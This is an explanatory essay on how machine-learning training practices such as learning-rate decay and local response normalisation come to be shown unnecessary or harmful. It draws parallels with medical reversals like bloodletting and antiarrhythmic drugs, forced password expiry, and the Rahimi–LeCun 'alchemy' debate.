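# Identifying machine learning practices that turn out to be harmful or unnecessary

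## What counts as an unnecessary or harmful training practice

In machine learning, a program called a model gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a person wrote. Building a model involves hundreds of small decisions, and developers make most of them by reusing what worked last time. A training practice is any step, component, setting or data choice that developers routinely use when they train a model, such as a schedule for slowing the learning down or a filter on the data.

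Some training practices rest on careful experiments, but others spread because a successful model happened to include them. When researchers removed these, the model did as well or better. Early in the modern era of neural networks, Bengio (2012) set out the standard advice of the day in *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures* and told readers that it "should be challenged", because very often nobody had formally validated it. Research groups also disagreed about how to train a network.

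### How developers build a language model

Many recent disputes over training practices concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error. The learning rate sets the size of each step.

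In pretraining, developers start with a network with random parameters and train it on a vast body of text to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). This produces a base model, which can continue a text but, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, is generally not yet suited to practical uses. All later training is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a scoring method rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a program that checks a mathematical answer. It may also come from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many recipes also include direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers,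 one better and one worse.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented one such recipe in full. They pretrained their base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then used 100 billion tokens of material such as mathematics and code for "midtraining", and then 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text that the models can handle. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning followed. The 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days for the base model and about 9 for post-training on 1,024 processors, at a notional price of $2.75 million. The recipe in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) is similar, with 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining.

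The later steps vary more. *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of open models, lists OLMo 2 as going through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order, while Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO and had a final alignment stage. One branch of Olmo 3 was trained without supervised fine-tuning. So a whole stage can also count as a practice, because someone can leave it out and see what happens.

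In an ablation, researchers remove one component and compare the result with the full system. They also use the word more loosely for swapping one component for another. For example, according to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the company's engineers replaced the standard form of attention (the part of the network that lets each token draw on earlier ones) in a 3-billion-parameter model with a form that needs a much smaller memory cache. After training on 100 billion tokens, they got the same performance.

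Chance complicates any such comparison. A number called the seed determines the random choices in a training run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data, and training the same recipe with a new seed gives slightly different scores. The tests themselves also add noise. Ettinger and colleagues made many of their decisions on small models, whose scores often differed too little to distinguish from that noise, so they pooled related tests, used more examples and dropped some of the noisiest tests. These steps make the measurement steadier, but they don't show how much the model itself would have varied, which requires repeated runs with new seeds.

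### The effect of a practice, and three verdicts on it

The effect of a practice is a difference between two averages:

Δ = average outcome with the practice − average outcome without it

The averages are over seeds, and both sides get equal compute and tuning effort. A negative Δ means harm when higher is better, as with accuracy, and a positive Δ means harm when lower is better, as with an error rate or a loss.

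Equal compute matters because a practice that slows training uses up time in which the plainer recipe could have trained further. Equal tuning effort also matters, but it is easier to overlook. Different recipes need different settings, so a researcher who searches hard for a new method's best settings but leaves the old method at its defaults mostly measures the benefit of tuning. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares eleven optimisers, the rules that turn the slope of the loss into parameter changes. After a fair search for each optimiser's best settings, most of the speedups that earlier work had claimed over AdamW, the usual choice, disappeared. The best remaining speedup shrank as models grew, to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

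Poor tuning can also make a good practice look bad. Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, added batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard mean and spread, to two image-recognition networks and changed nothing else. With the new layers placed after each non-linear step, accuracy rose from 47.1% to 49.9% in CaffeNet but fell from 61.9% to 59.6% in GoogLeNet. *Batch Normalization* (2015), which introduced the method, reported a better result. With the layers placed before each non-linear step and nothing else changed, its image network reached its old accuracy in fewer than half the training steps. The paper notes, though, that simply adding the layers does not take full advantage of the method. It also raised the learning rate, made it decay six times faster, removed dropout (switching off random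 units during training), cut the penalty on large weights fivefold and shuffled the data more thoroughly, which alone raised accuracy by about 1%. The loss in GoogLeNet therefore applies to that particular set-up and is weak evidence about batch normalisation with settings that suit it.

With Δ in hand, it is possible to keep apart three verdicts that people tend to run together.

- A practice is **superseded** if it helped in its time and something better then replaced it. Its Δ was positive under the old conditions.
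- It is **unnecessary** if removing it changes the outcomes that matter by less than a margin that the researchers fixed in advance. A test too noisy to detect a difference does not establish this.
- It is **harmful** if removing it makes an outcome that matters better, under stated conditions and by more than chance would explain.

A reversal is a finding, from a controlled test, that an established practice is no better than doing less or than what people did before. Replacing a practice with a better one is not in itself a reversal.

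### Why a verdict needs its conditions and its outcome

Whether a practice counts as unnecessary or harmful often depends on the stated conditions, which include the size of the model, the amount of data, the number of passes over the data and the rest of the training recipe. The choice of outcome can matter as much, as learning-rate decay illustrates.

Developers usually reduce the learning rate to between zero and 10% of its peak towards the end of pretraining, because this lowers the loss. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) compared six decaying schedules with one that stays constant after a short warm-up. They then fine-tuned every model, searching for the best fine-tuning learning rate each time. The table gives Δ for decay in points of average benchmark score, using the best of the six decaying schedules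 at each stage.

| Model size | Δ after pretraining | Δ after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +1.7 | −0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | +0.8 | −1.1 |

Decay looks helpful to someone who stops at the base model but harmful to someone who goes on to fine-tune it. The 0.3 points at the smaller size are weak evidence for this, but the larger model provides stronger evidence. The pattern also held when Yano and colleagues added midtraining, where Δ at 8 billion parameters was +2.1 before fine-tuning and −1.1 after it.

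Even the results after pretraining are more mixed than the table suggests. At 8 billion parameters, the constant schedule had the worst loss of all seven, yet it beat four of the six decaying schedules on the benchmarks. Loss is a surrogate outcome here, a convenient measurement used in place of the one that matters. Yano and colleagues conclude more generally that picking the best model at each stage need not produce the best final model. This also limits their own result, because they left DPO and reinforcement learning to future work, and a finished chatbot has usually been through at least one of them.

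### A small example: local response normalisation

AlexNet, the network with which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, contained a component called local response normalisation. An image network computes many feature maps, each of which records how strongly some pattern appears at each place in the picture. The component takes the value *a*ᵢ of map *i* at one place and divides it by a quantity that grows with the values of the neighbouring maps at the same place:

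*b*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ / (*k* + α Σ *a*ⱼ²)^β

The sum runs over a few adjacent maps, five in AlexNet, and *k*, α and β are constants. A strong response thus reduces the responses next to it, an idea from neurobiology, where excited neurons subdue their neighbours. The component seemed to work. According to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), a blog summary of the AlexNet paper, it lowered top-1 error (the share of images for which the network's first guess is wrong) by 1.4 points and top-5 error (the share for which its five best guesses are all wrong) by 1.2 points.

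Two years later, in their paper on the VGG networks, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman trained an 11-layer network with and without the component.

| 11-layer VGG network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Without local response normalisation | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| With local response normalisation | 29.7% | 10.5% |

Δ is +0.1 points of error, so the network did very slightly worse with the component. This is not evidence of harm, because 0.1 points is only about 50 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and a different random seed could easily change the result by that much. The result does support calling the component unnecessary for this network and this task. Simonyan and Zisserman set no margin beforehand, but a gain as large as the one in AlexNet would have been easy to see.

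They also reported, without giving figures, that the component increased memory use and computing time, and they left it out of their deeper networks. Measurements on other networks show how much the added time depends on the machine. In *Exploiting Linear Structure Within Convolutional Networks for Efficient Evaluation* (2014), the two normalisation layers of a similar network took about 2% of the running time on an ordinary processor and 0.5% on a graphics processor. But *Modeling the Resource Requirements of Convolutional Neural Networks on Mobile Devices* (2017) reported that the same kind of layer took more than 55% of GoogLeNet's running time on one mobile device's processor.

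In *Comparative Study of Deep Learning Software Frameworks*, Bahrampour, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2015) measured AlexNet's peak memory use in the software package Caffe as 4.1 gigabytes with the component and 2.7 without it. They also changed the grouping of the network's filters, so the saving cannot be attributed to removing the component alone. In one other software set-up, the same two changes increased memory use.

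The verdict does not apply to every network. The inventors of batch normalisation wrote that Inception, the network they worked on, benefits from local response normalisation but does not need it when batch normalisation is used, so "superseded" is the better word in that case. The survey *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes local response normalisation as "mostly deprecated".

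That description is accurate about what people used, but it doesn't prove any of the three verdicts, because components fall out of use for many reasons. Neon, one of the packages that Bahrampour and colleagues tested, did not support local response normalisation, so its users went without it whether or not it would have helped them. A variant of the technique came back in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017), a paper on generating images, where it changed little on most datasets but stopped signals from growing out of control when they otherwise would have.

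Later still, *Divisive Feature Normalization Improves Image Recognition Performance in AlexNet* reported gains of generally 1 to 2 points from a related operation, with the best results when batch normalisation followed it. This does not contradict the VGG result, because this version learns its constants from data and is used in all five of AlexNet's convolutional layers. But it is evidence that the whole idea was not worthless, even though the original component had fallen out of use.

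### What untested practices cost

The most obvious cost of an unnecessary practice is compute. A component that slowed every stage of Olmo 3's training by 2% would add about $55,000 to a bill of $2.75 million, and each team that copied the recipe would also pay for the slowdown in its own training.

A practice is more seriously harmful when it makes models worse. Mishkin and colleagues noted that the most common way of lowering the learning rate in image networks, a tenfold cut whenever progress stalls, was "adopted with no parameter search". In their tests, a linear decline gave 49.3% accuracy, against 47.1% for tenfold cuts at fixed intervals, a gain of about two points that anyone could have found by testing.

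Few people check whether a training practice is unnecessary or harmful, partly because they copy recipes from others. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions* recounts that Sutskever once described a strong "oral tradition" in training neural networks, with tricks that newcomers learned best by working beside experienced people. Much more is written down now, but developers still copy. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) points out that the first Qwen models started from Llama's architecture and Kimi K2 from DeepSeek-V3's, and that developers inherit optimisers and training settings in the same way. Copying makes sense because an established recipe reflects years of other people's debugging. The playbook's rule for departing from one is "Never change anything unless you've tested that it helps."

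This rule is sensible for a team with a deadline, and it puts the burden of proof on the change, so an inherited part stays until somebody runs the experiment to test it. Such experiments take a lot of compute. *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a commentary on the playbook, reports that ablations and debugging for SmolLM3 took over 160,000 processor-hours, more than half the number used for the final run. Outsiders can't find the fault by comparing finished models either. If a widely copied recipe contains a harmful setting, all the models that descend from it have that setting, and there is no model without it for comparison.

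## How medicine and computer security found out which practices did not work

Some researchers have compared machine learning to medicine, where this problem arose long ago. For centuries, European doctors treated pneumonia by bloodletting, either opening a vein or putting leeches on the skin. They bled so many patients that anyone who wondered whether it helped had few unbled patients for comparison. When doctors began to compare groups of patients, their first results contradicted each other.

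### Louis counts his pneumonia patients

In 1833 France imported 42 million leeches for medical use, according to the James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy*. The figure reflects the influence of François Broussais, a Paris doctor who taught that every fever came from an inflamed organ and should be treated with leeches over that organ. Pierre Louis, a physician in the city's hospitals, doubted the theory and reviewed his own case records. In *Recherches sur les effets de la saignée dans quelques maladies inflammatoires* (1835), Louis asked whether patients bled in the first four days recovered more readily than those bled later, "other things being equal".

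He had 77 suitable cases of pneumonia, all in people who had been healthy until they fell ill. The figures below come from an 1836 review of his work, *An Essay on Clinical Instruction*.

| First bleeding | Patients | Deaths | Death rate | Average illness among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 4 | 41 | 18 | 44% | 17½ days |
| Days 5 to 9 | 36 | 9 | 25% | 20 days |

The death rate was 19 points higher with early bleeding, a result that Louis called "startling and apparently absurd". With death rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ patients, a rough 95% interval for the true difference is

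(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

Here that gives 19 ± 21 points, or about −2 to 40. Chance alone could therefore explain the gap, but the result is also consistent with a treatment that killed dozens of extra patients in every hundred.

Louis's comparison had a worse problem than chance, which epidemiologists now call immortal time bias. Patients in the late group had to live until at least day five to be bled for the first time, so anyone who died sooner could only be counted in the early group. Louis's totals don't show how many of the 18 deaths in the early group came before day five. If five did, the comparison among patients still alive on day five would be 13 deaths in 36 against 9 in 36, and the gap would shrink from 19 percentage points to 11. About ten such deaths would close it.

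The same rule distorts the last column of the table in the opposite direction. A patient first bled on day eight must still have been ill that day, so the late group excludes fast recoveries and early bleeding appears to shorten the illness. James Jackson, a Boston physician, found a similar pattern when he checked Louis's findings against 34 cases of his own. An 1837 review, *Researches on the Effects of Bloodletting in Some Inflammatory Diseases*, reports that patients who entered his hospital in the first four days of illness were recovering by about day 11½ on average. The average was nearly day 15 for those who entered on day five or six, and day 25 for the three who entered on day 14 or 15. Jackson concluded that early admission mattered more than bleeding, and the reviewer credited the hospital's strict diet and rest. But part of the pattern arises because patients who were still ill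 when admitted on day 14 could not have recovered by day 11.

Louis suspected that patients bled late might already be past the worst, so he compared the severity of symptoms in the early and late groups and found no difference. He also noticed that the early group contained nearly twice as many people over fifty, which could have raised its death rate. He concluded that bleeding had a much smaller effect than doctors believed, but that they should still use it for severe inflammation of an important organ.

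Louis's data could not have supported a stronger conclusion, since he had bled all 77 patients. Donné, a former pupil of his, pointed this out at the time. He wrote that the only correct method was to compare patients treated without bleeding with equally severe cases treated with it. An English digest of 1835, *Spirit of the Foreign Periodicals*, reported Donné's objection with approval, but its reviewer decided that the death rates must reflect a mistake or some unnoticed difference between the groups, and that Louis had taken too little blood. Bouillaud, another Paris professor, drew about four and a half pounds from each pneumonia patient, while Louis drew two and a half at most, and only about one in eight of Bouillaud's patients died. But the two men's patients were in different hospitals, and nothing showed that they had been equally ill.

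### How the choice of patients can reverse a result

Twenty years later, the Leipzig professor Wunderlich did have unbled patients for comparison, and his figures favoured bleeding. His *On Bloodletting in Pneumonia* (1857) reported that 3 of the 47 patients whose veins his clinic had opened died (6.4%), compared with 13 of the 76 who lost no blood at all (17.1%). Mortality was 11 percentage points lower in the first group, with a rough 95% interval of 0 to 22 points lower. This result is statistically about as strong as Louis's, but in the opposite direction.

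The two men were asking different questions, since Louis compared early bleeding with late and Wunderlich compared bleeding with none. A simpler reason not to take the Leipzig figures at face value is that doctors chose whom to bleed. Imagine 100 sturdy patients, of whom 5% will die, and 100 frail ones, of whom 20% will die, and suppose that bleeding has no effect. A doctor who thinks frail patients can't tolerate the treatment bleeds 80 of the sturdy and 20 of the frail. Eight of the 100 bled patients die, compared with 17 of the 100 unbled. The useless treatment appears to halve the death rate, with numbers much like Wunderlich's. If the doctor had bled mostly frail patients, the same treatment would have appeared to double it.

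Wunderlich saw part of the problem and left out 14 patients who had arrived at the hospital already dying, most of whom had not been bled. If he had counted all 14 as unbled, the death rate among unbled patients would have risen from 17% to 30%, making bleeding look even better. But he could not remove the effect of the many smaller judgments about who seemed strong enough to be bled.

A Buffalo doctor named Gay reported in 1855 that the 14 patients he had bled by the third day recovered in 7.9 days on average, while the eight he had not bled took 13 days (Hunt, *Abstract of the Proceedings of the Buffalo Medical Association*). He believed the patients he had not bled had milder disease, so he took their slower recovery as good evidence for bloodletting. The evidence is weak, because there were only 22 patients and Gay's own opinion was the only measure of severity.

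The remedy is to take the choice of treatment away from the doctor, an idea older than any of these counts. *The 'bloody Moloch'*, a history of the subject, describes how the physician Jan Baptist van Helmont challenged his traditional colleagues to divide fever patients into two groups by casting lots, and to bleed and purge only one group. Louis himself imagined 500 patients "taken indiscriminately" for one treatment and 500 for another. Alexander Lesassier Hamilton, a military surgeon, claimed in his 1816 thesis to have taken part in an experiment that assigned 366 sick soldiers in rotation to three surgeons, only one of whom bled his patients. That surgeon lost 35 men, and the other two lost 2 and 4.

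If Hamilton's trial happened, it was far better evidence than anything Louis or Wunderlich had. His biographer thinks he almost certainly made it up, partly because his detailed diaries never mention it. The James Lind Library's *Alexander Lesassier Hamilton's 1816 report of a controlled trial of bloodletting* finds no strong reason to doubt him. Either way, Hamilton's report had little influence. William Osler, one of the most respected physicians of his day, was still recommending bloodletting for pneumonia in 1892.

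### Heart drugs that fixed the measurement and killed patients

Random assignment became routine in medical trials in the second half of the twentieth century. It removed the bias that arises when doctors or patients choose the treatment, but researchers still had to decide what to measure, as the history of a group of heart drugs shows.

After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Patients with these beats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors reasoned that a drug that suppressed the beats would prevent deaths. Several drugs did suppress them. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of how these drugs then reached the market. The US drug regulator and the manufacturers held a conference on whether trials should measure deaths or only extra beats.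 The experts disagreed, but measuring extra beats was cheaper and was chosen. Doctors then prescribed the drugs widely, even though Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the theory, had warned that only a minority of patients needed such treatment.

Fewer extra beats were a surrogate outcome, and nobody had checked that improving it saved lives until the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987. Its investigators first gave each patient a drug and admitted to the main trial only those whose extra beats it suppressed, so the drugs had already improved the surrogate outcome in everyone who took part. The investigators then randomly assigned each patient to continue the drug or take a placebo. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports the deaths over an average of ten months for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide.

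| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The difference is 4.8 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of 2.5 to 7.2. The practice was harmful, and most of the extra deaths came from the problem the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early, in April 1989, once the excess deaths were clear.

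The companies already had records on more than 3,000 people who had taken the two drugs. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) points out that those records showed no sign of the danger, while a trial with about 725 people on the drugs revealed it within ten months. This is probably because people with damaged hearts die fairly often anyway. An extra death or two among every twenty or thirty patients seems to be caused by the disease unless there is a similar group without the drug for comparison.

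A smaller experiment had come close to discovering the problem. In 1980, researchers gave 48 people with suspected heart attacks a related drug, lorcainide, and gave 47 a placebo. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that recordings in the sixth week showed severe arrhythmias in 2 of 24 patients on lorcainide and 13 of 34 on placebo. Over the six weeks, however, nine patients on lorcainide died, compared with one on placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was effective against arrhythmia and noted that they had not designed the study to measure survival. They did not publish it until 1993. The recordings were also flawed because they left out patients who had already died. A drug that killed the people most prone to arrhythmia would lower the rate of arrhythmia among the survivors.

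Cardiologists still argue about which patients the finding against flecainide applies to. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, accept the trial's finding but think doctors have applied it too broadly. About 78% of the patients had joined the trial within 30 days of a heart attack, most had weakened hearts, and over a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow. Guidelines later ruled out the drug for people with many other kinds of heart disease, whom the trial had not included.

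Some newer evidence looks reassuring. In one comparison of people with stable coronary disease and another rhythm disorder, 9.1% of those on flecainide died within three years, against 19.3% of those on a different class of drug. But doctors had chosen who got which drug. The researchers matched patients on recorded characteristics, which helps but can't correct for anything the records left out, the same problem Wunderlich had. In a different set of records, patients with obstructed arteries did worse on flecainide's class of drugs than on an alternative. Karakasis and colleagues think this evidence justifies new trials but not yet a change in practice.

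### How often established treatments fail a test

Single cases like these don't show how common the problem is. Researchers tried to find out in two surveys of leading medical journals. For *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) read ten years of original articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 1,344 that tested a medical practice. They sorted these articles by whether the practice was new or established and whether it beat what it was compared with.

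| | Better than the comparison | No better |
|---|---|---|
| New practice | Replacement: 756 | Back to the drawing board: 165 |
| Established practice | Reaffirmation: 138 | Reversal: 146 |

Another 139 articles were inconclusive. Reversals made up 11% of all 1,344 articles, but that rate is a poor measure of established medicine, because 981 of the articles tested something new and so couldn't reverse an old practice. Of the 363 articles that did test an established practice, 146 (40%) reversed it and 138 (38%) reaffirmed it.

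*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez et al., 2019) is the second and larger survey. It covered *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal* from 2011 to 2017, so the two surveys don't overlap. It found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices, which is 13% of all the trials and 24% of the 1,644 that tested an established practice.

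Different definitions of "established" may explain much of the gap between 24% in one survey and 40% in the other. Prasad and colleagues put 27% of their articles in that category, while the later survey put 54% of its trials there. The later survey counted a practice as established if a guideline recommended it or if there was proof of even occasional use outside research. A looser definition brings in more practices that doctors had never fully adopted, and these may fare differently when tested.

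Herrera-Perez and colleagues also checked their reversals against later evidence. They looked for a systematic review (a study that pools all the trials on a question) for each of 415 candidates and dropped the 19 that reviews contradicted. Of the remaining 396, reviews confirmed 209 (53%) and were inconclusive for 109, while 78 had no review. So when a review reached a clear answer, it agreed with the trial about 92% of the time. However, the check was not independent, because a review counted as confirmation only if it included the original trial.

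The word "reversal" is also used loosely here. The survey classed a trial as negative if the practice failed to show a statistically significant advantage, which can happen just because the trial is small. Some of the 396 practices may therefore have a modest benefit that the trial could not detect, which would mean they are not strictly "unnecessary". Others did harm. In one trial, people trying to lose weight lost significantly less with wearable activity trackers than without them.

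The rates also depend on the choice of journals. In the later survey, reversals made up 8.6% of original articles in the *New England Journal*, 5.3% in *JAMA* and 4.3% in the *Lancet*. Some of that spread may come from the different years and from how many trials each journal prints. Still, a twofold difference among three similar journals is a reason not to apply any of these figures to medicine as a whole. Editors at prestigious journals like surprising results, such as the overthrow of a common treatment, and researchers tend to test practices that somebody already doubts. The surveys show that established treatments failed often enough, in serious trials published by leading journals, that long use was poor evidence that they worked. They do not show that a quarter or two-fifths of what doctors do is useless.

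### Claims that outlive their refutation

A practice can continue after it fails a test. In *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (2007), Athina Tatsioni, Nikolaos Bonitsis and John Ioannidis measured how slowly beliefs change. They started from two much-cited 1993 studies that found less heart disease among people who took vitamin E. Those studies only observed people who chose to take vitamins, and such people may be healthier in other ways. Large randomised trials, including a prominent one published in 2000, later found no benefit.

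Tatsioni and colleagues then read papers that cited the 1993 studies and judged whether each still favoured vitamin E. Half of the papers from 2005 did. The share was higher for two other claims that had been contradicted. In 2006, 62.5% of papers citing a well-known article on beta-carotene against cancer were favourable, although trials had contradicted it about a decade earlier. For an article on oestrogen against Alzheimer's disease, the figure was 61.7%.

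Papers that also cited the contradicting trial were much less likely to support the old claim, so the claim may have persisted partly because some specialists did not know about the trial or chose not to mention it. Others knew the trials and argued that they had used the wrong dose, chosen the wrong patients or treated them at the wrong stage of the disease. Such objections are sometimes right, as the argument over flecainide suggests, but a defender can raise them against almost any negative result. These percentages measure opinion in print, which is only a surrogate for what doctors prescribe.

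### Forced password changes

Computer security also had a practice that nearly everyone followed and few had tested. For decades, organisations made their staff choose a new password every two or three months. They reasoned that the change would lock out anyone who had secretly stolen the old password.

This argument always had a gap, because with a change every 90 days, a thief who steals a password at a random moment can use it for 45 days on average, which is plenty of time to copy files or install a hidden way back in. The change might still limit the damage, provided the new password is hard to guess from the old one. Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter tested that condition in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010).

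The researchers obtained the scrambled passwords of about 10,000 closed accounts at their university, which had required a change every three months. Each account had a sequence of 4 to 15 passwords. The researchers used standard cracking tools to recover as many as they could. This left more than 7,700 accounts for which they knew at least one password and could try to guess a later one. To imitate a thief who had an old password, their program started with that password and tried the small changes that people tend to make, such as raising a number by one or swapping a letter for a similar-looking symbol.

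For 17% of the accounts, the program found the next password in fewer than five guesses, few enough to try on an ordinary login page without being locked out. An attacker who had also stolen the file of scrambled passwords could test guesses at full speed, and in that case the program broke about 41% of the new passwords within seconds.

The study could only include accounts with at least one password weak enough to crack, and people who choose weak passwords may also be the ones who change them lazily. This attack failed on the other 59% of new passwords. Zhang and colleagues also did not compare break-ins at organisations with and without forced changes, which would have tested the practice directly. They tested the mechanism that was supposed to make the practice work and found it much weaker than its supporters had assumed. This is a good reason to doubt that forced changes help, but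 it does not prove that they do harm.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argues that users choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to replace them. Its guidelines bind federal agencies and influence many companies. In 2017 NIST advised that organisations "should not" require periodic password changes. The current version, published in 2025, changed "should not" to "shall not", which made the advice a requirement. Both versions require a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen the password.

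The first change in wording came seven years after the 2010 study, and the ban came after fifteen. The original advice was based on little evidence. Bill Burr, who wrote NIST's password recommendations in 2003, told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2017 that he regretted much of what he had done. He had wanted to study real passwords, but NIST's administrators refused to give him access to theirs, so he relied largely on a paper from the 1980s.

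### Who runs the test

Burr lacked data, and Louis had plenty of data but none on patients who had not been bled. The heart drug companies had thousands of patients and a measurement that improved, but they had no comparison group and no count of deaths to compare with one. The arrhythmia trial provided both. Its investigators had to give a placebo to 743 people when many doctors believed the drugs saved lives, a decision that could look reckless before the results were known.

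Someone also needs a reason to pay for the trial. Of the 396 reversals in the larger survey, 64% came from trials with no industry money and 9% from trials funded by industry alone. Over roughly the same period, industry funded between 35% and 49% of the trials in the main US registry. Companies do sometimes fund tests of established products, but people who weren't selling the practice funded most of the trials that overturned one.

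## Comparisons of machine learning with alchemy and early medicine

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, told several thousand colleagues at NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, that their field had become alchemy. He was accepting an award for an old paper he had written with Ben Recht, and the two had prepared the talk together. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports that Rahimi credited alchemists with discoveries in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine. He said they also believed that they could turn base metals into gold and, as quoted in the news report *Google AI Expert*, "that leeches were a fine way to cure diseases".

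If the comparison holds, machine learning probably has some practices that work for reasons practitioners misunderstand and others that don't work at all, and practitioners probably have trouble telling which are which.

### The argument over alchemy

In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that by "alchemy" they meant a way of working that produces practical results without much understanding, and that they did not intend it as an insult. They mainly wanted researchers to replace "trying things until they work" with controlled experiments like those physicists run, not to add more mathematics. They called "because it worked" a justification of last resort. *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* (Hutson, 2018) distinguishes this complaint from the better-known worry that researchers can't reproduce each other's results. A method can give the same result every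 time even when nobody knows which part of it is responsible.

The addendum also corrected some of the talk's evidence. In one example, a network failed to train after a small change in how the software rounded numbers, which seemed to show that training was fragile. A colleague traced the failure to an ordinary software bug. The change had rounded a setting of Adam, a popular optimiser, from 0.999 to 1, which made the program divide by zero. The addendum kept two other examples, in which adding the same numbers in a different order led training to very different solutions.

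According to the addendum, developers adjust the design of a network until the usual optimisers can train it, so an optimiser that reduces training error faster can do worse on new data. Because the parts of a recipe have been selected to work together, removing one part and leaving the rest alone may make that part look more valuable than it is.

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, replied the next day that the comparison was insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that working devices have nearly always come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because he believed the same attitude had once led researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years. The networks worked,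 but nobody could guarantee that training would converge, so researchers turned to methods with better theory. LeCun compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

His history is a good argument against waiting for a theory before using a method, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular practice works, because he lists only devices that succeeded. Doctors also used bloodletting, which didn't help, long before anyone understood pneumonia. And a steam engine can run well with a useless part in it, so the success of neural networks as a whole is little evidence that each component is useful.

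Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than their first exchange suggested. Synced reports that Rahimi replied within hours that the rigour he wanted was "simple experiments, simple theorems". LeCun liked the idea but doubted that there would be simple theorems about neural networks, just as there is no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity. *Perhaps AI Is Modern Alchemy. And That's Not a Bad Thing* describes a later talk in which LeCun called deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) an engineering science. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a blog post by a cryptography teacher, defends the search that LeCun had mocked, arguing that when the aim is to understand the terrain, it makes sense to start where the light is good and work outwards.

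### An earlier charge of alchemy

Half a century earlier, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made a harsher comparison in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He argued that early successes in AI resembled the alchemists' success in distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt, which was real but encouraged centuries of wasted attempts to make gold. Rahimi complained that nobody understood methods that worked, whereas Dreyfus thought the methods of his day could not reach their goal at all. He predicted that handling everyday language and riddles would require "computers of an entirely different sort" from digital ones.

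Language models now handle both on digital computers, so this prediction failed. Dreyfus has a partial defence, because he was mainly attacking programs that followed explicit rules, whereas these models learn from examples. Papert (1968) replied scornfully in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*.

Dreyfus did, however, notice what may be one of the first unnecessary practices in AI. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to search for proofs. Simon considered heuristics the core of human problem-solving. The program proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook. Another program, by Hao Wang, used no heuristics and proved all 52 in under five minutes. Wang's result shows that the task didn't require heuristics. Dreyfus went further and concluded that they were "a positive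 handicap" on problems of this type, but the comparison doesn't establish this because the two programs differed in other ways.

### Cargo cults, cooking and medicine

François Chollet, then at Google, told Hutson that researchers "gravitate around cargo-cult practices" and rely on "folklore and magic spells". The term "cargo cult" comes from stories about Pacific islanders who built imitation airstrips after the Second World War, hoping that supply planes would return. In a cargo-cult practice, people copy the visible features of something that succeeded but not what made it succeed.

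If copying machine learning recipes is like a cargo cult, some parts of a standard recipe should be removable without effect. Local response normalisation, which did not improve the VGG network's accuracy, is a good example. But the comparison does not hold for whole recipes, because no planes landed on the cults' imitation airstrips, while a developer who copies a good recipe without understanding it usually gets a working model.

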